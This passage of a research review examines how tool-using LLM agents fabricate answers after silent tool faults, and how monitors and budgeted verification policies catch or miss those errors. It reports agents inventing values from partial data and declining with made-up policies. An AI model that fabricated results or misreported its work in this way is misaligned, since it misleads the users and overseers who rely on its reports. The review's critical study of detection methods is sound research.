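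The fabrication rate depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission. In 78.1% of the runs where permission was denied, the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

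Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. It usually accepted the first result and built its answer on it.

In a separate experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. When the tool returned partial data, which gives the agent something plausible to calculate with, 35.2% of runs ended in a fabrication, compared with 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

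### What a monitor can recover

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. A second, stronger model supervised the agent once an error had appeared, and a series of checks examined the final answer:

1. Code recalculates any sum, average or count from the rows that the tools returned, and rejects the answer if it differs.
2. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tools' results, and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
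3. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate it.
4. A model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one asked.

The agent can revise its answer once after a rejection. An earlier version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

| Share of faulted runs | No monitor | Monitor without step 4 | Full monitor |
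|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The monitor reduced fabrication overall but helped least with partial data, because recalculating a total from the same incomplete rows gives the same result. The $32,000, for example, is exactly the sum of the rows that the agent received. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never intervened, because it starts supervising only after an error appears and none appeared in those runs.

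Checking the row count could reveal that a tool returned only part of a table, if the database separately reports how many rows the full table has. If the faulty tool instead counts the rows it returned, the count will match and the check will miss the fault.

The monitor as a whole also adds substantial computation, since the supervising model made 6.4 calls per run on average, while the agent took 11 steps. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the supervision from that of the coded checks, so it doesn't show that the code produced the overall gain.

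A monitor that reads only the agent's log and calls no model performed worse in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026). The researchers corrupted tool calls in 374 runs but kept the calls valid under the schema. The monitor raised an alarm in 3.2% of these runs and in 3.5% of uncorrupted runs of the same tasks. It reacts mainly to execution errors, and a corrupted call that is still valid executes normally.

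Across all tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the same monitor withheld 33.5% of answers and reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same share at random would have reduced it to about 37%. That difference is small, and two identical runs of this model differed on about 15% of labels.

A narrower check can still be worth running. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, checked whether each result had a shape that its tool can return. This caught 46% of injected corruption without flagging any of 1,825 healthy runs. The check finds corruption that changes the shape of a result, but Dubey concludes that detecting plausible wrong values requires an outside reference. *Outcome Monitors* uses declared rules about what a successful tool call should achieve and has a similar limit, since faults that those rules can't describe remain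 an open problem.

### When the tool declares its failure

The effect of an error message is even clearer when the agent has no other way to obtain the answer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for single values, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool. The tool never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's result couldn't support, or declined for a false reason such as an invented policy. The table shows results for 688 requests that instructed the model to base its answer on the tool's value.

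| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A "redacted" label in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% |
| A record without the required field | 14.0% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A declared timeout or server error | 0.0% |

The first six rows, in which the tool reported its status as "ok", average 18.8%, compared with zero when the tool reported an error. The instructions had similar effects on three other models, although the smaller ones gave dishonest responses more often.

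Cut-off text was the least harmful undeclared fault here, but partial data was the most harmful in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. Text that stops before an account balance contains no balance to report, while half of a revenue table can still be added up. Declaring a failure doesn't always prevent fabrication, since agents denied permission still fabricated in 15.3% of Kaynar and colleagues' runs. Their tasks had several steps and alternative sources of data, which gave the agents more ways to arrive at a wrong value.

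Sethi and colleagues reduced the share of dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% by requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Software can read this line with almost no computation. When the model wrote FAILED, the response was honest more than 99.6% of the time. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would write FAILED after a usable result.

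Other instructions worked less well on subtler faults. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and the share of silent faults they reported went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to invent values. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but went from 38% to 40% when the data were partial. An instruction to look more carefully can help a model notice a "redacted" label, but it adds little when the result contains no sign of the fault.

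Written reasoning seems to help in some cases. When Kaynar and colleagues had the same agents act without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when the data was partial. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kraishan's finding about reasoning models, because Kraishan compared models with different training, not the same model with and without written reasoning.

These results suggest using simple checks to correct a tool's status message before the agent reads it, as well as to send outputs to a reviewer. If code finds a missing field or a redacted value, it can replace the tool's "ok" with an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues expect this to reduce dishonest responses but haven't tested it. This can work only for faults the code detects, so an outdated hotel price would still reach the agent without an error.

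### How common silent faults are

Fault-injection studies can't show how often tools fail in practice, because the researchers decide how often a tool fails. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, instead looked for existing faults in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They used language models to search documentation and bug reports for suspected faults and to write test cases for them. Two of the researchers then checked 198 cases covering 15 tools by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures.

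That is 46% of the cases, but it isn't the share of tool calls that fail, because the researchers wrote the cases to trigger suspected faults. They warn against treating the proportions as typical. The audit still shows that silent faults occur in tools that nobody has sabotaged.

Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the tools' APIs and 25 in the wrapper code that connects an API to the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. For example, one API returned an empty organism field for a biological model even though the tool's website displayed the organism. By contrast, most of the silent faults in Xu and Kraishan's experiments altered a value.

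Cross-step checks are poor at detecting missing data. A missing record doesn't cause a contradiction unless another step refers to it, and many of these faults recur on every call. If an interface always returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, a second call will return the same 1,000, and the two results will agree.

### An experiment on silent faults alone

Studies that mix declared errors with silent faults can make a monitor look better than it is, because the declared errors are easy to catch. An experiment on silent faults alone would show how much cross-step checks add:

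1. Inject faults that satisfy the schema and raise no error into live runs, at early and late steps, and let the agent continue. Include incomplete results as well as altered values.
2. Sort the faults by whether the correct value appears elsewhere in the run, follows from a constraint on other values, or appears nowhere.
3. Build a detector from simpler signals, such as the shape of the result, token entropy and the length of the run, and set its threshold to flag 1% of correct results.
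4. Add the cross-step checks, adjust the threshold to flag 1% again, and compare recall within each group.

The third step includes run length because failing runs tend to be longer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that much of the reported success in detecting agent failures comes from such regularities. A rule that always picked the last step as the cause of a failure was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the run. On failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. A cross-step check that had only learned to recognize long runs would likewise score well on a benchmark where failing runs are longer.

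With 400 faults in a group, an increase in recall from 20% to 30% would be more than three times its standard error. Estimating the 1% false-alarm rate requires more data. With 5,000 correct results, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points either way.

An operator would also need to know how common each kind of fault is in their own system, which requires strong checks on a random sample of tool results. Suppose cross-step checks catch 90% of faults when the correct value appears elsewhere in the run, 50% when a constraint reveals the fault, and 1% otherwise. The checks catch about 64% of all faults if these kinds make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the total, but only about 29% if the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%.

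## Whether adaptive verification beats a fixed strategy at equal cost

A signal that ranks outputs well can still be a poor use of money, because the operator computes it for every output and could spend the same money on more strong checks or a better first answer. In Anand and Singh's simulations of a degraded tool, adaptive verification beat the best fixed mixture of checks by between zero and 4.5 percentage points. Experiments with real language models are harder to interpret because few compare strategies at equal total spending.

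### What a fair comparison needs

Spending has to include the signal. Suppose an operator has N outputs, a share e of them wrong, and a budget of B strong checks. Checking at random finds eB errors on average. If computing the signal for one output costs as much as c strong checks, adaptive selection has B − cN checks left. Let p be its precision, the share of those checks that find an error. It finds more errors than random checking only if

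p > eB / (B − cN).

Suppose 20% of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the budget allows 200 checks. Checking outputs at random finds about 40 errors. Using a signal to choose which outputs to check beats this only if its precision, the share of chosen outputs that are wrong, is high enough to find more than 40. Token probabilities use almost none of the budget, so a precision just above 20% is enough. A signal that uses the equivalent of 0.05 checks per output leaves 150 checks and needs a precision above about 27%. At 0.15 checks per output, only 50 checks remain, and the precision has to exceed 80%.

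Comparing signal-based checking with always, never and random checking can show that the signal contains useful information, but not that the operator needs it, because a tuned fixed rule may do as well. For example, an airline could check every cancellation, and a software team could check the last step of every run. An operator could also spend the money on letting the model write for longer on its first attempt.

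Some checks change the output. A model that reconsiders its answer may repair a wrong one or spoil a correct one, and accuracy changes by the share repaired minus the share spoiled. If a second look repairs a fraction f of wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of correct ones, it helps an answer that is wrong with probability e only if ef > (1 − e)s, or

e > s / (f + s).

Confident errors should be counted separately, because adaptive selection can find fewer of them than random checking does. In the earlier worked example, the 125 flagged outputs included only 5 of the 100 confident errors, while checking 125 outputs at random would find about 12.

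### One threshold or several

*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* compares several ways to spend a fixed budget, including random checks. Its three signals come from token probabilities. Let m be the difference between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest tokens at a position. The signals are:

- the mean negative log-probability of the output,
- the smallest m anywhere in the output, with its sign reversed, so that one very uncertain token is enough to raise the signal,
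- the average of exp(−m), which is the probability of the second likeliest token divided by that of the likeliest.

Each output's score is a weighted sum of the three signals, with weights set on the first 50 outputs. The budget β is a share of the cost of checking every output. Some checks cost more than others, and the rules have to estimate each check's cost in advance from the length of the prompt. These estimates are poor, correlating at about 0.3 with the true costs.

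The main policies are:

- **Random:** check outputs at random until the budget runs out.
- **Static threshold:** divide each score by the estimated cost and check the output if the result is in the top share β of those seen so far.
- **Online learner:** adjust the weights of the three signals, and a price on the budget, as outcomes come in.
- **Stratified thresholds:** sort outputs into four groups by estimated cost and apply a separate static threshold in each, which checks about a share β of every group.

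All but the first are adaptive selection, since they use each output's signal. "Static" only means that the rule doesn't learn from outcomes.

The table shows the hit rate, or precision, which is the share of checked outputs that are wrong, averaged over ten runs with a 10% budget. MBPP is a set of short programming problems. The paper uses 500 of them and checks answers with unit tests. The MATH set has 5,000 problems.

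| Task and model | Random | Static threshold | Online learner | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, LLaMA3-8B | 63.0% | 71.2% | 68.9% | 88.2% |
| MBPP, Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 63.6% | 59.7% | 67.1% |
| MBPP, GPT-4o-mini | 51.3% | 51.1% | 52.4% | 59.2% |
| MATH, LLaMA3-8B | 60.5% | 84.8% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B | 24.2% | 52.4% | 35.6% | 32.2% |

The static threshold clearly beat random checking in four of the five settings. The more elaborate online learner did worse than the static threshold in those same four. Limited feedback doesn't seem to be the reason, because the learner's results changed by less than half a percentage point when it learned only from the outcomes of checked outputs.

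Stratified thresholds performed best on MBPP but worse than the static threshold on MATH. For LLaMA3 on MBPP, the score predicts errors better when the check's estimated cost is higher. The static threshold divides by that cost, so it tends to skip the outputs for which the score is most informative, while stratification reserves a share of the checks for them.

For Qwen3 on MATH, the signal seems to be useful only for a small set of outputs. A 10% budget allows about 500 checks, and the static threshold finds about 262 errors. Doubling the budget raises the total to about 384, so the second 500 checks have a hit rate of 24%, no better than random. If most of the first 500 outputs belong to one cost group, the stratified rule can check only about 125 of them and must use its remaining checks on other groups. The paper doesn't report how those outputs are distributed, but the results with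 different numbers of groups fit this explanation. The hit rate fell from 53% with a single group to 32% with four and 26% with eight.

The gated variant is meant to prevent such losses. It tries both rules on a warm-up sample and uses stratified thresholds only if they do at least as well there as the static threshold, and if both the error rate and the score's correlation with errors vary enough between cost groups. In a separate analysis with a 10% budget, the gated rule reached 82.6% for LLaMA3 on MBPP, compared with 84.7% for stratified thresholds and 68.9% for the static one. For Qwen3 on MATH, it fell back on the static threshold and matched its 52.5%. The warm-up used half of each dataset, or 250 labelled problems on MBPP, while a 10% budget on the other half allows only about 25 checks. An operator would need a long run of similar outputs to make that labelling worthwhile.

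One reason to doubt that the stratified rule's gains on MBPP would save an operator money is that a simpler rule might achieve them. In a control experiment with Qwen3, every check cost the same, so dividing the score by cost had no effect and the static and stratified rules were identical. Their hit rate was 74% with a 10% budget and 65% with a 20% budget, compared with 67% and 66% for stratified thresholds when costs varied. Much of the gain may therefore come from undoing the division by cost, which an operator could do by applying one threshold to the undivided score. However, the control included only 50 checks at the 10% budget, and the paper doesn't test this simpler rule under varying costs.

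The other reason is that the hit rate doesn't account for what each check costs or how many errors the rule finds in total. With a 20% budget for Qwen3 on MBPP, the static threshold checked 31% of the outputs in the lowest-cost quarter and 15% in the highest-cost quarter, while the stratified rule checked about 20% in each. Multiplying the share checked by the hit rate in each quarter gives about 64 errors for each rule, from about 107 checks for the static threshold and 101 for the stratified rule. The stratified rule therefore had a higher hit rate but found no more errors, and it shifted checks towards outputs with a higher estimated cost. Both rules had the same spending limit but may not have spent the same amount.

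The paper doesn't separate confident errors from others. Most errors also go unchecked, even at the best hit rate in the table. LLaMA3 got about 322 of the 500 MBPP problems wrong, and 50 checks at an 88% hit rate find 44 of them.

### Choosing between two scorers

Hajihashemi and Shen studied the choice between two small models that score answers. Each use of a scorer costs 0.10 or 0.20, where a strong check costs 1. Their method, OMVV, gives each scorer a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It then estimates each scorer's loss,

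λ(score − outcome)² + (1 − λ) × cost,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and multiplies the weight by exp(−η × loss). A scorer that is expensive or often misleading is therefore chosen less and less. The choice depends on past results and not on the answer at hand.

For comparison, Hajihashemi and Shen ran Kiyani and colleagues' SSV with each scorer alone. The table shows the share of problems solved correctly and the average verification cost per answer.

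| Task | Smaller scorer | Larger scorer | OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH problems | 67.8%, cost 0.371 | 69.8%, cost 0.343 | 73.3%, cost 0.308 |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0%, cost 0.372 | 72.5%, cost 0.396 | 85.5%, cost 0.366 |
| Trivia questions | 80.3%, cost 0.293 | 80.5%, cost 0.345 | 83.3%, cost 0.278 |
| Algebra problems | 92.7%, cost 0.272 | 93.8%, cost 0.370 | 96.7%, cost 0.263 |

OMVV was more accurate and cheaper than the single scorers on all four tasks, but it also used the agreement among five candidate answers, which they did not. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the gains to a combination of effects and did not test the single scorers with agreement added.

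One experiment suggests that switching between scorers contributed little to OMVV's gain. The MATH problems changed between easy and hard at different rates. When they came in blocks of 100, past results could guide the choice of scorer, and OMVV solved 2.5 percentage points more of the problems than the larger scorer alone. When easy and hard problems alternated one by one, past results did little to predict which scorer would suit the next problem, yet OMVV led by 3.8 points. Agreement probably explains more of the gain than switching does.

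The cost figures are also inconsistent. On MATH, OMVV's total of 0.308 includes 0.195 for strong checks. That leaves 0.113 for the scorers, so the smaller one would have handled about 87% of the answers. But Hajihashemi and Shen report that OMVV chose the smaller scorer with probability 55% on easy problems and 19% on hard ones. If half of the answers were to hard problems, those probabilities would make the total about 0.36, more than the larger scorer costs alone.

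They report false acceptances overall, without separating the wrong answers that all five candidates share, which agreement can't detect.

### Thinking again or thinking for longer

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares verification with spending the same compute on the first attempt, a comparison most studies leave out. The open model Qwen3-4B solves a problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A controller then either accepts the answer or asks the same model for a second look. In the second look, the model must construct at least two checks, such as substituting the answer into the equations, and repair the answer if they fail. This check is weak because the model can be wrong again.

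The controller predicts whether the second look will correct the answer. Its simplest version uses features such as the number of tokens, whether the attempt reached the limit and rough estimates of the problem's difficulty. It doesn't use a language model, while the other two versions are based on small ones. Dip and colleagues trained all three on 2,000 other MATH problems, and the table gives results for the most accurate one. MATH500 is a selection of MATH problems, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

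| Benchmark | Policy | Correct | Spoiled answers | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Accept first attempt | 59.0% | – | 4,313 |
| MATH500 | Always look again | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| MATH500 | Look again selectively | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| MATH500 | Limit of 8,192 tokens, no second look | 76.0% | – | 5,124 |
| GSM8K | Accept first attempt | 93.4% | – | 1,180 |
| GSM8K | Always look again | 93.4% | 1.3% | 2,932 |
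| GSM8K | Look again selectively | 94.5% | 0.0% | 1,335 |
| GSM8K | Limit of 8,192 tokens, no second look | 94.5% | – | 1,157 |
| CommonsenseQA | Accept first attempt | 76.5% | – | 2,234 |
| CommonsenseQA | Always look again | 72.3% | 5.9% | 4,794 |

Selective checking beat checking every answer. It used fewer tokens on both mathematics benchmarks and turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones, although the gain in accuracy on MATH500 could be due to chance. But a higher token limit achieved about the same accuracy as selective checking with 28% fewer tokens on MATH500 and 13% fewer on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the higher limit also used slightly fewer tokens than the lower one, because attempts that finish don't need an extra call to extract an answer.

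How often a second look repairs wrong answers and spoils correct ones determines when it is worthwhile. On CommonsenseQA, it repaired about 7.5% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.8% of correct ones, so by the formula above it would help only with answers that are more than 51% likely to be wrong. On MATH500, it repaired about 46% and spoiled 3.7%, which lowers the threshold to about 8%. These are averages, and some wrong answers are much easier to repair than others. Still, an operator who applied the MATH500 threshold to everyday questions would lose accuracy.

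Attempts that reached the token limit account for nearly all of the benefit. On MATH500, 45% of first attempts reached the limit. Only 12% of those were correct, and a second look raised this to 49%. Of the attempts that finished, 98% were already correct. Taking a second look only at attempts that reached the limit would score 75.7% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% for the simplest controller. On GSM8K, both would score 94.5%. The learned controller therefore adds almost nothing to a rule that anyone could write in advance, and a higher limit removes most of the cases where that rule applies.

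An attempt that stops in the middle is also not a plausible but wrong output. Of the 1,281 attempts that finished on GSM8K, about 55 were wrong. Selective checking left accuracy on the finished attempts unchanged and didn't turn any correct answers wrong, so it can't have repaired any of the 55. Dip and colleagues describe a "shared misconception", where the attempt and the second look follow the same wrong derivation, but they don't count how often this happens.

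### Checking single steps of a coding agent

An agent makes many decisions in a run, so an operator also has to choose which steps to check. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action a coding agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems in software projects. The table shows the share of problems that two agents solved and the cost relative to the same agent without a verifier.

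| Strategy | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5%, cost 1.00 | 72.6%, cost 1.00 |
| Three complete runs, then choose one | 75.9%, cost 3.50 | 74.3%, cost 4.19 |
| Untrained small model, every step | 76.4%, cost 2.26 | 72.5%, cost 2.03 |
| Trained small model, selected steps | 77.2%, cost 1.09 | 74.3%, cost 1.13 |

The selective strategy compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. It roughly matched or beat strategies that used two to four times as much computation, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The gain is small, however. On MiniMax, it is about nine of 500 problems, and the reported spread between runs is 1.4 percentage points without a verifier and 0.9 with one. Zou and colleagues also chose MiniMax's threshold using 202 of those 500 problems. The DeepSeek result is more convincing in this respect, because they didn't tune the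 threshold for that agent.

Zou and colleagues count the small model's computation as zero, although it has to read the run so far and score an action at every step. If the small model needs a twentieth of the computation the agent's model needs to read a token, one reading per step would add about 5% to the agent's input computation. That is substantial compared with the reported overhead of 9%, and the best version of the verifier calls the small model twice per action.

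They also tried fixed rules on MiniMax, running each rule once, with the agent's own model comparing five alternatives. Comparing at every fifth step solved 75.0% of the problems at a cost of 1.39. Comparing only in the closing phase, when the agent is about to finish, solved 76.6% at a cost of 1.29 and affected 4% of steps. The best selective result solved only three more problems than that. The closing-phase rule still uses a signal, because another model labels the phase of each step, and the cost of 1.29 excludes that labelling.

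The two results differ in the number of alternatives and in the model that compares them, so they don't isolate the value of the score. A direct test would use the trained small model for the comparisons and vary only whether steps are chosen by the score, by the phase, or at random at the same rate. Without this test, we can't rule out that the score may only identify steps near the end of the run.

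More comparisons can also lower the share of problems solved. On the 202 problems whose results vary most between runs, the agent alone solved 68.5%. With one version of the trained verifier, that rose to 72.3% when the verifier intervened at 0.5% of steps but fell to 67.2% when it intervened at every step. This is probably because the verifier sometimes replaces a good action with a worse one, but Zou and colleagues don't count how often this happens. Their signal is another model's judgment rather than the agent's own uncertainty, so it could in principle catch some confident mistakes. However, they don't report results separately for steps at which the agent was confident.

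### Choosing how to recover from a fault

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares policies for recovering from an agent's faults, with each policy allowed the same number of attempts. The paper's system classifies the fault from signals such as a timeout, a malformed argument or a rejection by a verifier, then chooses a matching response. For example, it might call a tool again after a timeout, but retrieve new documents if the old ones are out of date.

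With one attempt allowed on 100 tasks with injected faults, this system succeeded in 94.0% of cases, compared with 88.2% for making a new plan from scratch and 85.3% for retrying. The gain comes from matching the response to the fault, not from extra attempts. But the strategies may still differ in computation, since a new plan usually takes more than a retry.

Most of these signals also indicate visible faults. In a separate test with wrong but plausible results, the system returned none of them, while policies without a verifier returned some. That comparison measures the value of having a verifier, and the fixed policies would need the same verifier to measure the value of choosing adaptively.

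### Disagreement among answers as a trigger

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting confident errors separately. The researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each of 130 questions five times. The questions covered school mathematics, multiple-choice exams and instructions with a fixed constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. They took the majority answer as the model's output and used the entropy over the five final answers as the signal.

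| Five answers | Outputs | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Some disagreement | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

An operator who sent the 99 disputed outputs to a strong check would find 61 errors, compared with about 19 from checking 99 outputs at random. But the operator would miss all 40 errors that a model repeated five times, while random checks would find about eight of them. These confident errors made up 40% of all errors here, a larger share than in the counts from small open models.

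Arana and colleagues then tested a repair in which the model answered again with step-by-step reasoning and the new answer replaced the majority answer.

| Policy | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.6% | – |
| Repair disputed outputs | 92.3% | 737,865 |
| Repair all outputs | 100.0% | 951,624 |

Repairing the same number of randomly chosen outputs brought only a modest gain, so the signal clearly helps choose which outputs to repair. But the accuracies after repair are hard to believe. They are exactly what would result if every repair of an error succeeded and no repair made a correct answer wrong. Removing the 61 disputed errors leaves 40 errors in 520 outputs, or 92.3% correct, and removing all 101 gives 100%. Arana and colleagues attribute the perfect score partly to easy tasks, but it requires every model to be right on every question, and GPT-4o-mini had answered only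 60% of the exam questions correctly before the repair. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often such a repair works or does harm.

The paper also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning may improve answers whether or not the signal selects them. The token counts make this problem more serious. The two repair policies differ by 421 repairs and 213,759 tokens, or about 508 tokens per repair. If both totals include the five original samples, those samples account for about 688,000 tokens, or 93% of what the selective policy uses. Asking every model once for step-by-step reasoning, without sampling, would take only about 264,000 tokens. By the paper's figures, this fixed strategy would be more accurate than selective repair and use about a third as many tokens.

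The signal would be more worth using if the operator needed the five samples anyway, or if the next step were a human review that costs far more than generating a few hundred tokens.

### A trial that would settle the question

An operator or a research group could compare the policies on a single log in which every output has the result of a strong check. They could then replay any policy on the log and count what it would have found, without running new checks for each one. The trial would go as follows:

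1. Collect outputs from real use on several tasks. Run a strong check on all of them, and record the signals, the cost of each signal and the cost of each check.
2. Draw several more samples for every wrong output to separate confident errors from unstable ones.
3. Use one half of the log to tune each policy. Include a threshold on each signal, a learned controller and the best fixed rule based on the type of request or the position in the run.
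4. On the other half, compare these policies with random checking at several budgets. Charge each policy for all its spending, including the signal, and compare the number of errors found for the same total.
5. Run an additional arm that spends the same amount on the first attempt, through a higher token limit or a stronger model. This arm needs new outputs, and so does any check that changes an answer. For those checks, count repaired and spoiled answers separately.
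6. Repeat the comparison after a change of model without tuning the policies again.

The log has to contain enough errors to distinguish adaptive selection from the best fixed rule. Suppose the second half has 1,000 errors, of which adaptive selection finds 45% and the best fixed rule finds 40%. If 15% of the errors are found only by adaptive selection and 10% only by the fixed rule, the difference is about three times its standard error. At an error rate of 10%, the comparison needs 10,000 outputs, and the tuning needs more. Checking that many outputs is practical when the strong check is a test suite, but hardly practical when it is a human review.

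The case for adaptive selection would be strong if it found more errors than the best fixed rule at equal cost on most tasks and kept its lead after the change of model. If it beat only random checking, the signal would contain information that a simpler rule also captures. Even if adaptive selection found more errors overall, the number of confident errors it found could change the decision. If it found fewer of these than random checking, it would need some random checks as well, and the trial would show how much of its lead remained once their cost was included.
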